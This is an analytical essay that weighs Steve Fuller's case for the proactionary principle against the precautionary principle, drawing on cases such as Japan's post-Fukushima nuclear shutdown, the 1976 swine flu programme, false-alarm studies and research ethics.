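# Steve Fuller's case for the proactionary principle over the precautionary principle

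## The two principles and Fuller's version of the proactionary one

The precautionary principle holds that a credible threat of serious harm justifies restricting a technology or other activity before anyone has proved the harm. The rival proactionary principle makes freedom to innovate the default, and it requires people who want a restriction to justify it and account for the losses it would cause. Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004. He is a philosopher of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Since about 2012 Steve Fuller, a social philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, has argued that governments should replace the precautionary principle with More's.

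### Precaution, weak and strong

The phrase "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight". Historians and commentators disagree about how old the principle is, and Fuller gives the earliest date. In a 2013 essay for the Guardian, available from the Breakthrough Institute as *The Proactionary Principle*, he traces it to an early 19th-century German rule that each generation should inherit a comparable supply of wood. He argues that precaution still reflects that rule's static worldview.

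Other accounts date the precautionary principle to the 20th century. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), following the scholar Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, traces it to German legal and social thought of the 1930s. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds the principle in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and in English-language documents from 1982. *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle* (Eyres, 2020) says that German lawyers and lawmakers debated it in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the federal government formally introduced it in a report to parliament in 1984.

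German foresters certainly worried about wood for later generations, but their word for this was *Nachhaltigkeit*, or sustainability, which scholars usually trace to a forestry manual of 1713, according to *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011). So Fuller seems to have attributed the history of sustainability to precaution. This matters a little for his argument, because the forest is his evidence that precaution is static. On Boehmer-Christiansen's reading, the German concept of precaution was close to the opposite, because it meant good household management, a partnership of individual, economy and state to "manage change".

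In 1992 governments wrote the precautionary principle into both the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, and the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union. The Rio text is the standard example of a weak version. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This removes an excuse for inaction without requiring anyone to prove that a product is safe.

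The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is a strong version of the principle. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on it in January of that year at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not the public. The proposer therefore loses if neither side can prove its case. The statement doesn't require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, but it does call for an open, democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

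EU law lies between the two. In its 2000 guidelines, the European Commission required precautionary measures to be proportionate, based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and open to review as the science changed. It allowed but did not require measures to assign the burden of producing the evidence, a distinction that is important for Fuller's case.

### More's counter-rule

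More's principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which his Extropy Institute held in 2004. According to Fuller's *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), More was responding to President George W. Bush's Bioethics Council, which had called on scientists to lower their ambitions to enhance the human condition. In the fullest early text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More says there are nine component principles but lists ten. Some are ordinary good practice, such as openness and simplicity. The first sets the default by placing the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, because freedom to innovate is valuable.

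The proactionary principle also requires decision makers to estimate the opportunity cost of abandoning a technology, meaning the benefits people would lose, along with the risks of whatever they would use instead. They must treat natural and technological risks on the same basis. More gives the example of a chemical, which has the same effects whether it comes from a plant or a factory. Every decision should include a trigger for revisiting it once conditions may have changed.

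The proportionality item is the most demanding. Under it, More would consider a restriction only where the potential harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, he would have decision makers discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it. Any restriction should then match the size of the probable effects. Read literally, the test rules out restricting an activity because of a harm that would be enormous but is improbable.

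More accuses defenders of precaution of assuming that restrictions never do damage. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which were already four years old when More wrote and cover costs, proportionality and review, three of the four items above. More mainly adds equal treatment of natural and technological risk, and the default itself.

### Fuller's case and his rule

Fuller, an American who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at Warwick, came to the subject from outside environmental policy. Social epistemology is the study of how the pursuit of knowledge ought to be organised, and Fuller founded the field's first journal in 1987, according to *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*. Few other academics advocated More's proactionary principle. In 2013, two of Fuller's critics wrote that hardly any scholar outside transhumanism had discussed it and that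 no official policy cited it.

Fuller first made his case publicly in May 2012, in a newspaper essay, Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict*. In a longer article later that year in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture, and Society*, he argued that attitudes to risk would replace left and right as the main political axis. In February 2013 he hosted a workshop, the University of Warwick's *The Future of Governance in a Risky World* (2013), with René von Schomberg of the European Commission as guest. The Guardian essay also appeared in 2013. In 2014 he and Veronika Lipińska published *The Proactionary Imperative*, a book that turned the principle into a programme for the state. He debated the philosopher and Green politician Rupert Read in March 2016 (University of Warwick, *What Should Be Our Attitude Towards Risk*, 2016). In 2018 he published a paper on "precipitatory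 governance", his name for making policy on the assumption that some harm will occur and planning to get the most good from it.

Fuller states his rule most exactly in an interview from around the time of the book, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*. He says there that the proactionary principle should be "the overarching regulatory principle governing innovation". Precaution remains as a side constraint that can stop particular products without setting the general direction, and the burden of proof falls on "those who would enforce precaution in specific cases". Fuller calls this "roughly the exact opposite" of how EU legislation relates the two. Part of his reasoning is that laboratory experiments, simulations and clinical trials give regulators only a map of what might happen, and no amount of them can replace what people learn by intervening in the real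 setting.

Fuller keeps More's allocation of the burden of proof but changes who is meant to use the principle. More wrote to protect innovators from regulators, whereas Fuller wants legislators to adopt the principle as the "default setting" of a future welfare state.

To see how much the reversal changes, suppose a company develops a household lamp that uses half the electricity of existing lamps and gives off an unfamiliar kind of light. In one laboratory study, mice that lived under this light at high intensity lost some of their sight. Nobody has data on its effects on people, and a proper study would take five years.

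On Fuller's account, EU law puts precaution first. The company must show that the lamp does little damage before selling it, which it cannot do for five years. The electricity the lamp saves does not count in its favor, because precaution, as Fuller describes it, keeps out innovations with great capacity for harm "regardless of benefits". Under Fuller's own rule, the company can start selling at once. A regulator who wants to stop it must show that damage is probable, and one study of mice at high intensity is not enough. The missing data come from customers over the first five years, while the authorities watch for injuries and people who lose their sight receive compensation.

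EU law, as the EU's official legal site EUR-Lex summarises it in *The precautionary principle*, fits neither description. Consumers and their associations must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous, except when it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. A lamp is none of these, so its maker would not normally have to prove it safe in advance. But the authorities could invoke the precautionary principle because of the mouse study, and they might then require the company to prove that the lamp is not dangerous. They would have to decide this case by case, because the requirement "cannot be extended generally to all products".

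Fuller's picture is therefore roughly right for a new pesticide but wrong for the lamp. He partly concedes this in the 2014 essay, where he grants that the EU has not adopted precaution "categorically" but complains that officials treat it as a default when drafting laws. The two approaches still differ, because European authorities may act on a possible harm without a good estimate of its probability, while Fuller's regulator has to wait.

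### Are the principles really opposites?

J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, then both at the University of North Texas, think the opposition between the two principles comes mostly from caricature. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), they place both principles on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent for how much people should know before they act. The two ends, spreading wholly unknown chemicals around the world and shutting down all industry, are caricatures that nobody proposes. Between these extremes, More accepts restrictions on harms that are probable and severe, and many defenders of precaution accept that restrictions carry risks too, so two officials with different principles could easily write the same regulation.

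They also reject Fuller's description of precaution as risk-averse. In their vocabulary, a *risk* has a known probability and an *uncertainty* does not. The precautionary principle applies when someone has identified a possible harm but doesn't know how likely it is, and its purpose is to turn that uncertainty into a risk before people act. The lamp's critics might accept a one-in-a-million chance of eye damage, but they object to not knowing the probability.

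Holbrook and Briggle argue more broadly that no principle should make the decision, partly because what a principle recommends depends on what its user already fears or wants. Their running example is fracking, the injection of fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. The worst outcome is pollution for an environmentalist and a poor return for a venture capitalist, and both can claim to be taking precautions. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about wind and solar power. Holbrook and Briggle also appeal to autonomy, arguing that people who let a principle settle the matter beforehand have not really decided anything and have hidden the values behind the outcome. They would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk", a case-by-case discussion of who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear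 which potential harms, and who should repair them.

The point about fear and interest is a good one, and it counts against anyone who expects to deduce policies from either principle. The autonomy argument is weaker. A burden of proof does not produce a verdict by itself. Judges who presume innocence still have to weigh the evidence, and they rely on the presumption only when the evidence doesn't settle the case. A case-by-case discussion also takes time, and in the meantime the lamp is either on sale or not. Holbrook and Briggle's own example shows this. In *Knowledge kills action*, the revised version of their essay, they observe that New York had imposed a moratorium on fracking while it studied the effects, whereas Texas and Pennsylvania were drilling and fixing problems along the way. The technology and the general state of knowledge were the same, but the states had different defaults,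 and only Texas and Pennsylvania had wells.

Fuller and Lipińska answered the original essay by email over three days in March 2013, and the journal that had published the essay printed the correspondence as Briggle, Fuller and colleagues' *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's “Knowing and Acting”* (2013). Lipińska objected that the essay reduced precaution to a tool of inquiry. She wrote that everyone agrees someone should assess risks, but that a principle also contains a value judgement about which risks are acceptable. Holbrook replied that the essay was meant to undermine precaution as a principle. Briggle said that it makes sense to call a person "a proactionary" to describe their worldview, without supposing that there is one proactionary principle that turns the worldview into policy.

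Fuller answered that the worldviews are central to the dispute, which he saw as being about what human beings are for. In his account, precautionaries find meaning in being part of nature, while proactionaries think nature has no meaning until people use it. On procedure, he argued that principles limit one another in practice and that judges differ in which one they give priority. One judge might presume that fracking is bad until its supporters make a case for "minimal damage", while another might presume that it is good until its opponents make a case for "probable damage". Holbrook was not persuaded. He thought Fuller and Lipińska were sneaking a particular philosophy into policy, with its view of humanity's future already fixed.

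Fuller conceded that people start from one position or the other and then haggle "until common ground is reached". He still wanted the two camps to organise like political parties and sharpen their differences, so that the uncommitted majority could see what was at stake. The same thought probably lies behind his later, much shorter reply, *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation*. There Fuller (2018) acknowledges that the two positions have developed in relation to each other and cites Holbrook and Briggle's doubt that they are absolute opposites, but says that he continues to treat them as such "for purposes of normative clarity". That is a reason to separate the positions sharply in an argument about values, but it does not rebut the claim that working regulators end up near the middle.

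The remaining difference between the principles is smaller than Fuller's rhetoric suggests, but it still has consequences. To use the two phrases in his fracking question, they disagree only about products whose makers cannot show that the damage is minimal and whose opponents cannot show that it is probable. The precautionary principle stops these products, and the proactionary principle allows them. New technologies tend to start in this group because the evidence to show either does not yet exist. The size of the group depends on how much proof each side must provide. If a regulator could meet Fuller's burden of proof with one credible study, his system would treat the lamp much as the EU does. "Probable damage" is a far higher bar, and in the interview, where he states the rule most fully, he does not say how much proof he would require.

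## Does precaution protect the status quo?

Fuller wants regulators to allow untested products because he thinks a government that stops them ends up defending the status quo. In his Guardian essay, *The Proactionary Principle*, he argues that policy makers in a welfare state may want to promote people's prospects as well as protect them, but they put protection first, and the two "pull in opposite directions". Officials who see themselves as protectors can always find another risk to reduce, so reducing risk can become an end in itself. Almost any change brings some new risk, so keeping what exists then looks like the safest policy.

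### The state as protector

Fuller's example is a proposal for a third chamber of the British parliament, with a veto on behalf of future generations. He wonders how people progressed this far without such a chamber, and whether creating one would prevent further progress.

The proposal came from Rupert Read, who later debated Fuller at Warwick. In *Guardians of the Future*, a paper for the think tank Green House, Read (2012) suggested choosing the chamber's members by lot, like jurors. These Guardians could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and, on petition, force a review of existing laws. Read also suggested, as an option, letting them initiate legislation, partly so that they would not get a reputation as "nay-sayers".

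So the chamber could challenge existing arrangements as well as defend them. If parliament had subsidised coal for decades, the Guardians could reopen the question. But Read also considers letting them strike down existing laws. He suggests requiring a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote for that, while a simple majority might be enough to veto a new law. A law already in force would then be harder to stop than a new one that did equal damage to future people. Fuller doesn't mention this voting rule, but it supports his complaint better than the veto does.

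The Guardian published Fuller's essay in July 2013 as part of a series on precaution. Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, opened the series with *Why the precautionary principle matters*, which defended precaution as a way to combine scientific rigour with democratic accountability. In *You're sure of a big surprise*, Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, objected that Fuller had set a transhumanist slogan beside a well-developed principle. Stirling later made a similar complaint about "proactionary" principles in general in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), calling them "relatively casual concepts" next to decades of negotiation and court decisions. Stilgoe and Stirling are right that precaution is the more developed principle, but that doesn't settle whether Fuller is right about its effects, because courts can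 spend decades refining a rule that keeps good products off the market.

Stirling's other answer addresses precaution's effects. He says that precaution, properly applied, covers every option, including doing nothing, and need not lead to a ban. Regulators can instead require labels, licences, monitoring or compensation schemes. He also sees innovation as a branching process in which holding back one technology gives another an advantage. In his examples, resistance to nuclear power helped renewables, and resistance to genetically modified crops helped a form of conventional breeding that uses genetic markers to pick the parent plants.

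The American regulation of nitrites in bacon in the late 1970s is a good example in support of Stirling. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes the case. Nitrites prevent botulism, but scientists had found that they react in the body to form carcinogens called nitrosamines. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines, and bacon had stayed on sale.

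Japan's experience counts against his argument. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, report that power companies restarted old and often idle coal, gas and oil plants. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. Holding back nuclear power did help other technologies, but mostly older and dirtier ones. Which technology gains seems to depend on what is ready to take over.

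Fuller's permissive default also seems unlikely to be harder on established companies. Fuller observes that cars and personal computers succeeded by exploiting the weaknesses of market leaders, and the expensive safety tests required by a strong precautionary rule could protect such leaders from small rivals that can't afford them. But a permissive default also benefits products already on sale. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, were once innovations. By the time the evidence against them accumulated, large industries depended on them. Stirling lists both among the cases in which interested parties exploited scientific uncertainty, and he argues that established interests are best placed to impose their view of the evidence on regulators. If critics carry the burden of proof, a company can keep its product on the market by keeping the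 evidence unclear.

### Models that do not last

Fuller also thinks that precaution puts too much trust in present-day science. In the Guardian essay he jokes that a model that predicts the end of the world in 50 years will "be gone in 25". Scientists regularly reinterpret their data and produce new projections, so a government that restricts a technology because of today's projection may give up benefits to avoid a disaster that scientists later stop predicting.

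He is right that models change, but he needs them to change in a particular direction. The model that replaces a forecast of disaster might forecast a worse or an earlier one. Even if revisions are equally likely to go either way, they do not always cancel out. Suppose that a model predicts three degrees of warming and that damage grows with the square of the warming, which gives 9 units of damage. If the next model is equally likely to predict two degrees or four, the damage will be 4 units or 16, an average of 10. The average forecast is still three degrees, but doubt about the model has made the expected damage larger. (If damage levelled off as warming increased, doubt would make it smaller.)

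Stirling would say that Fuller is criticizing the wrong people, because those who trust models too much are the ones who do conventional risk assessment, in which analysts put a single probability on each outcome. He recommends precaution for what Holbrook and Briggle call uncertainty, and also for cases where nobody knows all the possible outcomes. He argues that scientists had not expected the mechanisms behind ozone depletion and "mad cow" disease at all, so their error went beyond underestimating a probability. No model can predict a harm from a mechanism its builders haven't thought of, so errors of this kind make a technology look safer than it is. Fuller could reply that models also leave out the remedies that people will invent, which is true but gives no general reason to think that old models exaggerate danger.

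Some warnings are exaggerated, and the best example in Hansen and Tickner's chapter is the American swine flu programme of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Scientists at the time believed that new strains appeared at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next, that major epidemics came every eleven years, and that virulent strains came back after sixty or seventy. The outbreak fitted all three theories. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people out of 200 million had received it when officials suspended the programme over its side effects, and the epidemic never came.

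Hansen and Tickner concede that the planners may have had too much faith in science's ability to predict the outbreak, which is Fuller's point. But the case fits poorly with his claim that precaution protects the status quo, because precaution led Ford to launch an enormous new intervention. Caution also led one member of the advisory committee, who was worried about putting foreign material into so many bodies, to suggest stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer.

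Fuller also does not consistently distrust forecasts. In his 2018 paper he starts from the consensus forecast that the world will warm by at least two degrees by the end of the century. He calls this "highly likely" and suggests that entrepreneurs start investing based on it. People who want to profit from a disaster have to rely on current models as much as people who want to prevent it.

### The pandemic as a test

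Fuller applied similar ideas to the Covid-19 pandemic while it was still under way. In *A Post-Truth Proactionary Look at the Pandemic*, written in early April, Fuller (2020) argued that part of what was new about Covid-19 was the attention it received. After a doctor in Wuhan raised the alarm on social media, health systems all over the world began watching for the same disease. Fuller thought doctors would now attribute to Covid-19 illnesses and deaths that they would earlier have classed as extreme cases of familiar diseases, and that they would also reclassify past cases. He called this an "observer effect", in which the more people look for Covid-19, the more likely they are to find it.

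Fuller expected the reputations of some policies to reverse once the final toll was known. By his account, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had told a parliamentary committee that 20,000 British deaths would be a "good outcome". Fuller predicted that critics might claim victory even if the government met this target, because the two sides were competing to define success. In a related IAI News article, *Creating the Covid-19 story*, he called the figures for deaths and tests "indefinitely revisable".

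Fuller was right that testing affects the number of recorded cases. But excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, does not depend on diagnosis. If a doctor writes "Covid-19" on a death certificate instead of "pneumonia", the total number of deaths stays the same. So if relabelling had produced most of the recorded Covid-19 deaths, total deaths would have stayed close to normal.

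The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that about 14.9 million more people died worldwide in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, with a range from 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19 over the same period. The larger figure includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and it depends on an estimate of normal deaths, so it isn't a count of people the virus killed. But there is a large excess under any reasonable baseline. The toll changed as people learned more, as Fuller had said it would, but it went up. British deaths also far exceeded the target of 20,000, so we don't know how critics would have treated a government that met it.

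### Harms prevented and benefits forgone

Fuller argues that the way people compare acting with not acting favours precaution. Suppose a government bans genetically modified crops. Supporters credit the ban with preventing environmental damage, and opponents blame it for the loss of the science and harvests the crops would have brought. Fuller calls these claims "equally speculative", since both describe a world that never existed. But he thinks people find the prevented harm more real, perhaps because they can connect it to something the government visibly did. He wants governments to count the lost benefits too.

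Claims about the harm that precaution prevents and claims about the benefits it forgoes both depend on what would have happened otherwise, but that doesn't make them equally speculative. Researchers estimate what would have happened by comparing similar groups or relying on mechanisms they understand, and some of their estimates are much better than others. It is easier to estimate how many cancers a ban on a known carcinogen prevents than what a field of research would have produced if anyone had started it. Fuller appeals to the law of negligence, which holds people responsible for harm they cause by failing to act. But he admits that he needs a broader idea of negligence than the usual legal one, because he would include the failure to promote people's capacity to innovate. A court would have trouble establishing whom such a failure had harmed and how much.

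Sometimes the lost benefit is concrete, and economists have tried to measure it for Japan's nuclear shutdown. Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. Electricity prices rose after the reactors closed, by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. The economists used these regional differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the accident. They found that households cut their consumption by about 3 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in price. Higher prices also increased deaths in hours when the temperature was below freezing but had no statistically significant effect at other temperatures, as one would expect if people were dying because they had turned down the heating.

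Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices, or 320 a year. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be over 4,500. They cite a newspaper's estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, and report no deaths directly attributable to radiation and a projected 130 in the long run. They conclude that stopping nuclear power contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

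That conclusion is less secure than the finding about cold weather. The evacuation deaths and projected radiation deaths total 1,362, more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities, so the comparison depends on extending the result to places the economists did not study. Prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and the economists mention that oil was expensive in 2012, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. On the other hand, they leave out deaths from air pollution caused by the extra fossil fuel.

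The bigger problem with the comparison is that closing the reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. To judge the decision, we would have to compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths from future accidents that the closure prevented, and nobody knows how many it prevented. The abstract of the version that Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi published in 2021, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, no longer compares the shutdown with the accident, but it keeps the finding that higher prices led to more deaths in cold weather.

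Other economists have found a similar effect in summer. After the accident, the Japanese government asked people to save electricity and set different targets for different regions. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) used these regional differences to show that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

So precaution can kill people, and Fuller is right that these deaths are hard to see. Neidell and colleagues also note that nobody can identify a particular person who died because of the price of electricity. Stirling would answer that Japan applied precaution selectively, to nuclear power but not to the fossil fuels that replaced it, and he calls such selective use illegitimate. His version of the principle would have avoided the mistake. But if every bad result counts as a misuse of precaution, no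 evidence could count against the principle, and Fuller's complaint is about what officials actually do.

### How often are the alarms false?

If officials take possible harms too seriously, we would expect them to often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. To find out whether they do, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, collecting 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a false alarm. They compared each case with the current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

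Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four real ones. One was the swine flu programme. Another was the warning label that the United States required on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The third was the slow approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. In the fourth, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

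The study is good evidence that critics of regulation use weak examples, but it shows much less about how often regulators are wrong. The 88 cases came largely from a few critics' books and articles, not from a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. The definition of a false alarm also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges one, since it excludes unsettled cases. A ban on a harmless product would not count as a false alarm until scientists established that the product was harmless, and they have less reason to study a product that nobody can buy. Stirling helped to edit the agency's first report in the series, in 2001.

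More importantly for Fuller, an alarm is false in this sense only if the risk does not exist. He complains that officials give up too much to avoid risks, including real ones. Nuclear accidents do happen, so Japan's shutdown would not count as a false alarm however many people died of cold. Hansen and Tickner discuss the long pause in American reactor construction and reject it as an example because accidents, waste and high costs were all real concerns. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Neidell and colleagues, since officials may seldom invent dangers and still give up too much to avoid real ones.

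### Learning by intervening

Fuller's remaining reason for letting innovations go ahead, given in his interview, is that nothing can replace intervening in the real setting. In the Guardian essay, he reports the proactionary view that restrictions put humanity at greater risk because they prevent the kind of radical experiments that led to great advances in the past. He acknowledges that proactionaries may "overstate their case".

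This is partly right, because some side effects are so rare that only mass use can reveal them, as happened with the swine flu vaccine. According to Hansen and Tickner, by mid-December 1976 officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. A trial with 10,000 volunteers would most likely have found no cases.

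The vaccination campaign revealed the side effect because doctors were reporting cases to a central agency and most Americans had not taken the vaccine, so they could serve as a comparison. A company that simply puts a product on sale provides neither central reporting nor a comparison group. Fuller recognizes part of this, since he insists that private experimenters publish all their results, good and bad.

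The same episode counts against the stronger claim that nothing else will do. While the programme was still under discussion, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease would be mild. These small, cheap studies were correct, and the programme's scientists knew of the British results. The reassurance about saccharin also came largely from biology. Researchers worked out how it caused cancer in rats, and the mechanism did not appear to apply to humans.

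Restrictions are interventions too. When Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, some regions had depended on them more than others, so economists learned how higher electricity prices affected death rates there. New York's moratorium on fracking allowed the same kind of comparison with Texas. If governments learn by trying things, they can learn from banning a technology as well as from introducing one, provided that another government makes the opposite choice.

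Learning from use is also slow when the harm takes years to appear. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner reported that most reviews of mobile phones had found no probable hazard from less than ten years of use, but that many still advised caution because chronic diseases can take longer to develop. If a product causes a disease that takes twenty years to appear, its first customers will have used it for that long before anyone can learn from them.

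## Who takes the risks and who is compensated

If people learn about new technologies by using them, as Fuller recommends, some of them will get hurt. Libertarian transhumanists mostly treat this as a private matter, in which individuals may alter their own bodies but must live with the results. Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipińska want the state to take part. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, a blogger's review of their book, they think individual freedom alone would not modernise society quickly or mobilise many people. They propose a welfare state that encourages people to take risks and compensates those who lose.

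### A welfare state for gamblers

In a 2014 essay, Fuller blames the philosopher John Rawls for the welfare state's "image problem". Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would want to avoid a very bad fate, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller thinks this response to uncertainty is driven by fear. He prefers to see humanity as "a seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes, never loses more than it can bear and learns from each loss. He says only entrepreneurs now have a licence to live like this, perhaps because they are already rich. His welfare state would extend that licence to everyone.

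He presents this as a return to an older tradition. In the Breakthrough Institute interview he traces an American "proactionary state" through the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society programmes. In the 1960s the federal government experimented openly on the population, for instance by busing children to distant schools to mix classes and races. Fuller thinks welfare states later lost this ambition and settled first for stabilising the fortunes of the poor, then for reducing income inequality.

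Fuller proposes compensating people for harm instead of preventing it. He thinks governments should encourage risks comparable to those our ancestors took, but monitor and publicise the results better and provide "adequate compensation, if not restitution, for those violated in the process". Yet he also writes that proactionaries do not want protection from the worst consequences of their own actions, only recognition for having done what they could. An injured research volunteer chose the risk but was harmed by someone else's experiment, and Fuller does not say whether the volunteer should receive compensation or only recognition. The gambler comparison has a similar weakness, because humanity can survive losses that kill individual volunteers.

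### Who volunteers?

Fuller and Lipińska want citizens to have a "right" or a "duty" to be active in science. The choice of word matters a lot, because a duty, unlike a right, would make taking part compulsory.

Fuller has complained that today's research ethics boards, which approve studies on human beings, would have blocked many experiments from before 1980. This is surely true, but some of those experiments should have been blocked. From 1932 to 1972, for example, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe how the disease progressed.

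The bioethicist Carl Elliott raised Tuskegee in a review of the book for New Scientist. In an extract on the Genetic Literacy Project website, he quotes Fuller and Lipińska as saying that many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science". He doubts that the two know how this sounds to disabled people or ethnic minorities, whose past abuse led to the present rules. Scalambrino's more sympathetic review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska* (2014), quotes Elliott's view that the real issue is "who exactly is expected to take those risks".

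Fuller and Lipińska reply, in passages that Scalambrino also quotes, that regulators always worry about who will be harmed before they ask who will benefit, however many people are on each side. They think this keeps citizens from chances of a much better life, and they would rather "teach people about the risks they already take". That is a fair answer to a board that turns away an informed volunteer, but it doesn't answer Elliott, because the men at Tuskegee were neither informed nor volunteers.

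The number of blocked experiments does not show that the boards slow medicine down. The blog Utopia or Dystopia points out that Fuller assumes this without proving it, and that if weak rules produced faster medical progress, the Soviet Union or China should have led the world. The comparison is crude, since those countries differed from the West in many other ways, but the burden of proof is on Fuller.

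Another of his examples is a research ship outside territorial waters, where scientists could run experiments that boards at home would refuse. The ship would still be subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, so its owners would presumably register it in a permissive one. A volunteer injured on board might then struggle to find a court that would hear a claim for compensation.

Fuller's third example is an experiment Facebook ran in 2012. For a week, it altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether their own posts changed. In the interview, Fuller calls the resulting scandal mainly a problem of "rhetoric". He guesses that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had told them explicitly that they could have the results for their own use.

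Perhaps they would have, but Facebook could have found out by asking them. Access to the results is also worth more to some users than to others. A statistician could use Facebook's data, but a depressed teenager who had spent a week reading gloomier posts probably could not. The journal *Sociology* printed a symposium on the book, with reviews by Michael Hauskeller (2015) and Daniel Chernilo (2016) among others. David and Meredith object in their contribution, *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, that the book would let everyone steer research however unequally informed they are.

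### A trial that harms some and helps others

To see what Fuller's compensation would involve, suppose a company tests a drug for a degenerative nerve disease on 200 volunteers. Five of them suffer permanent liver damage and can no longer work. Doctors use their cases to work out a safer dose, and 50,000 later patients each gain several healthy years.

The volunteers consented to a risk of unknown size, because nobody could tell them the chance of liver damage before the trial measured it. Fuller measures progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept risk, and these volunteers could know at most how uncertain the risk was. If taking part were a duty, they would not have accepted the risk freely either.

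Fuller doesn't say in his essay who should compensate the injured volunteers, but his reasoning suggests that the later patients should. He says that successful innovations benefit others more than they benefit the innovators and investors, and that people owe a debt to those who came before them. If each injured volunteer needs £2 million over a lifetime, the total is £10 million, or £200 per patient, which most would gladly pay.

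But many trials produce no useful drug, and so no later patients. Suppose nine similar trials fail for each one that succeeds, and each of the ten injures five people. Revenue from the successful drug then has to cover compensation for 50 injured people, at £2,000 per patient. No private company would voluntarily pay for its rivals' failures, so the state would have to collect the money through a levy or taxes. This is a good argument for Fuller's welfare state over the libertarian alternative, in which the injured get whatever their contracts and the courts provide.

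A company that must pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, but pooling removes that reason if the state pays every claim. The EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation already requires ethical review and also requires member states to have compensation systems for injured participants. Compensation is therefore compatible with a precautionary system, and Fuller's proposal is distinctive because it relies on compensation instead of prevention.

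Adequate compensation is harder to define. A volunteer might accept a one-in-40 chance of liver damage for £20,000 but refuse certain damage at any price. Paying all 200 volunteers £20,000 in advance would cost £4 million, less than half the cost of supporting the injured. Everyone would have received a price they had agreed to, but the five injured volunteers would have £20,000 and no livelihood. If "adequate" means anything close to restitution, the state has to consider the injury itself as well as the price agreed beforehand. It would also have to decide whether to pay for lost earnings, which would make injuries to poor people the least expensive to compensate.

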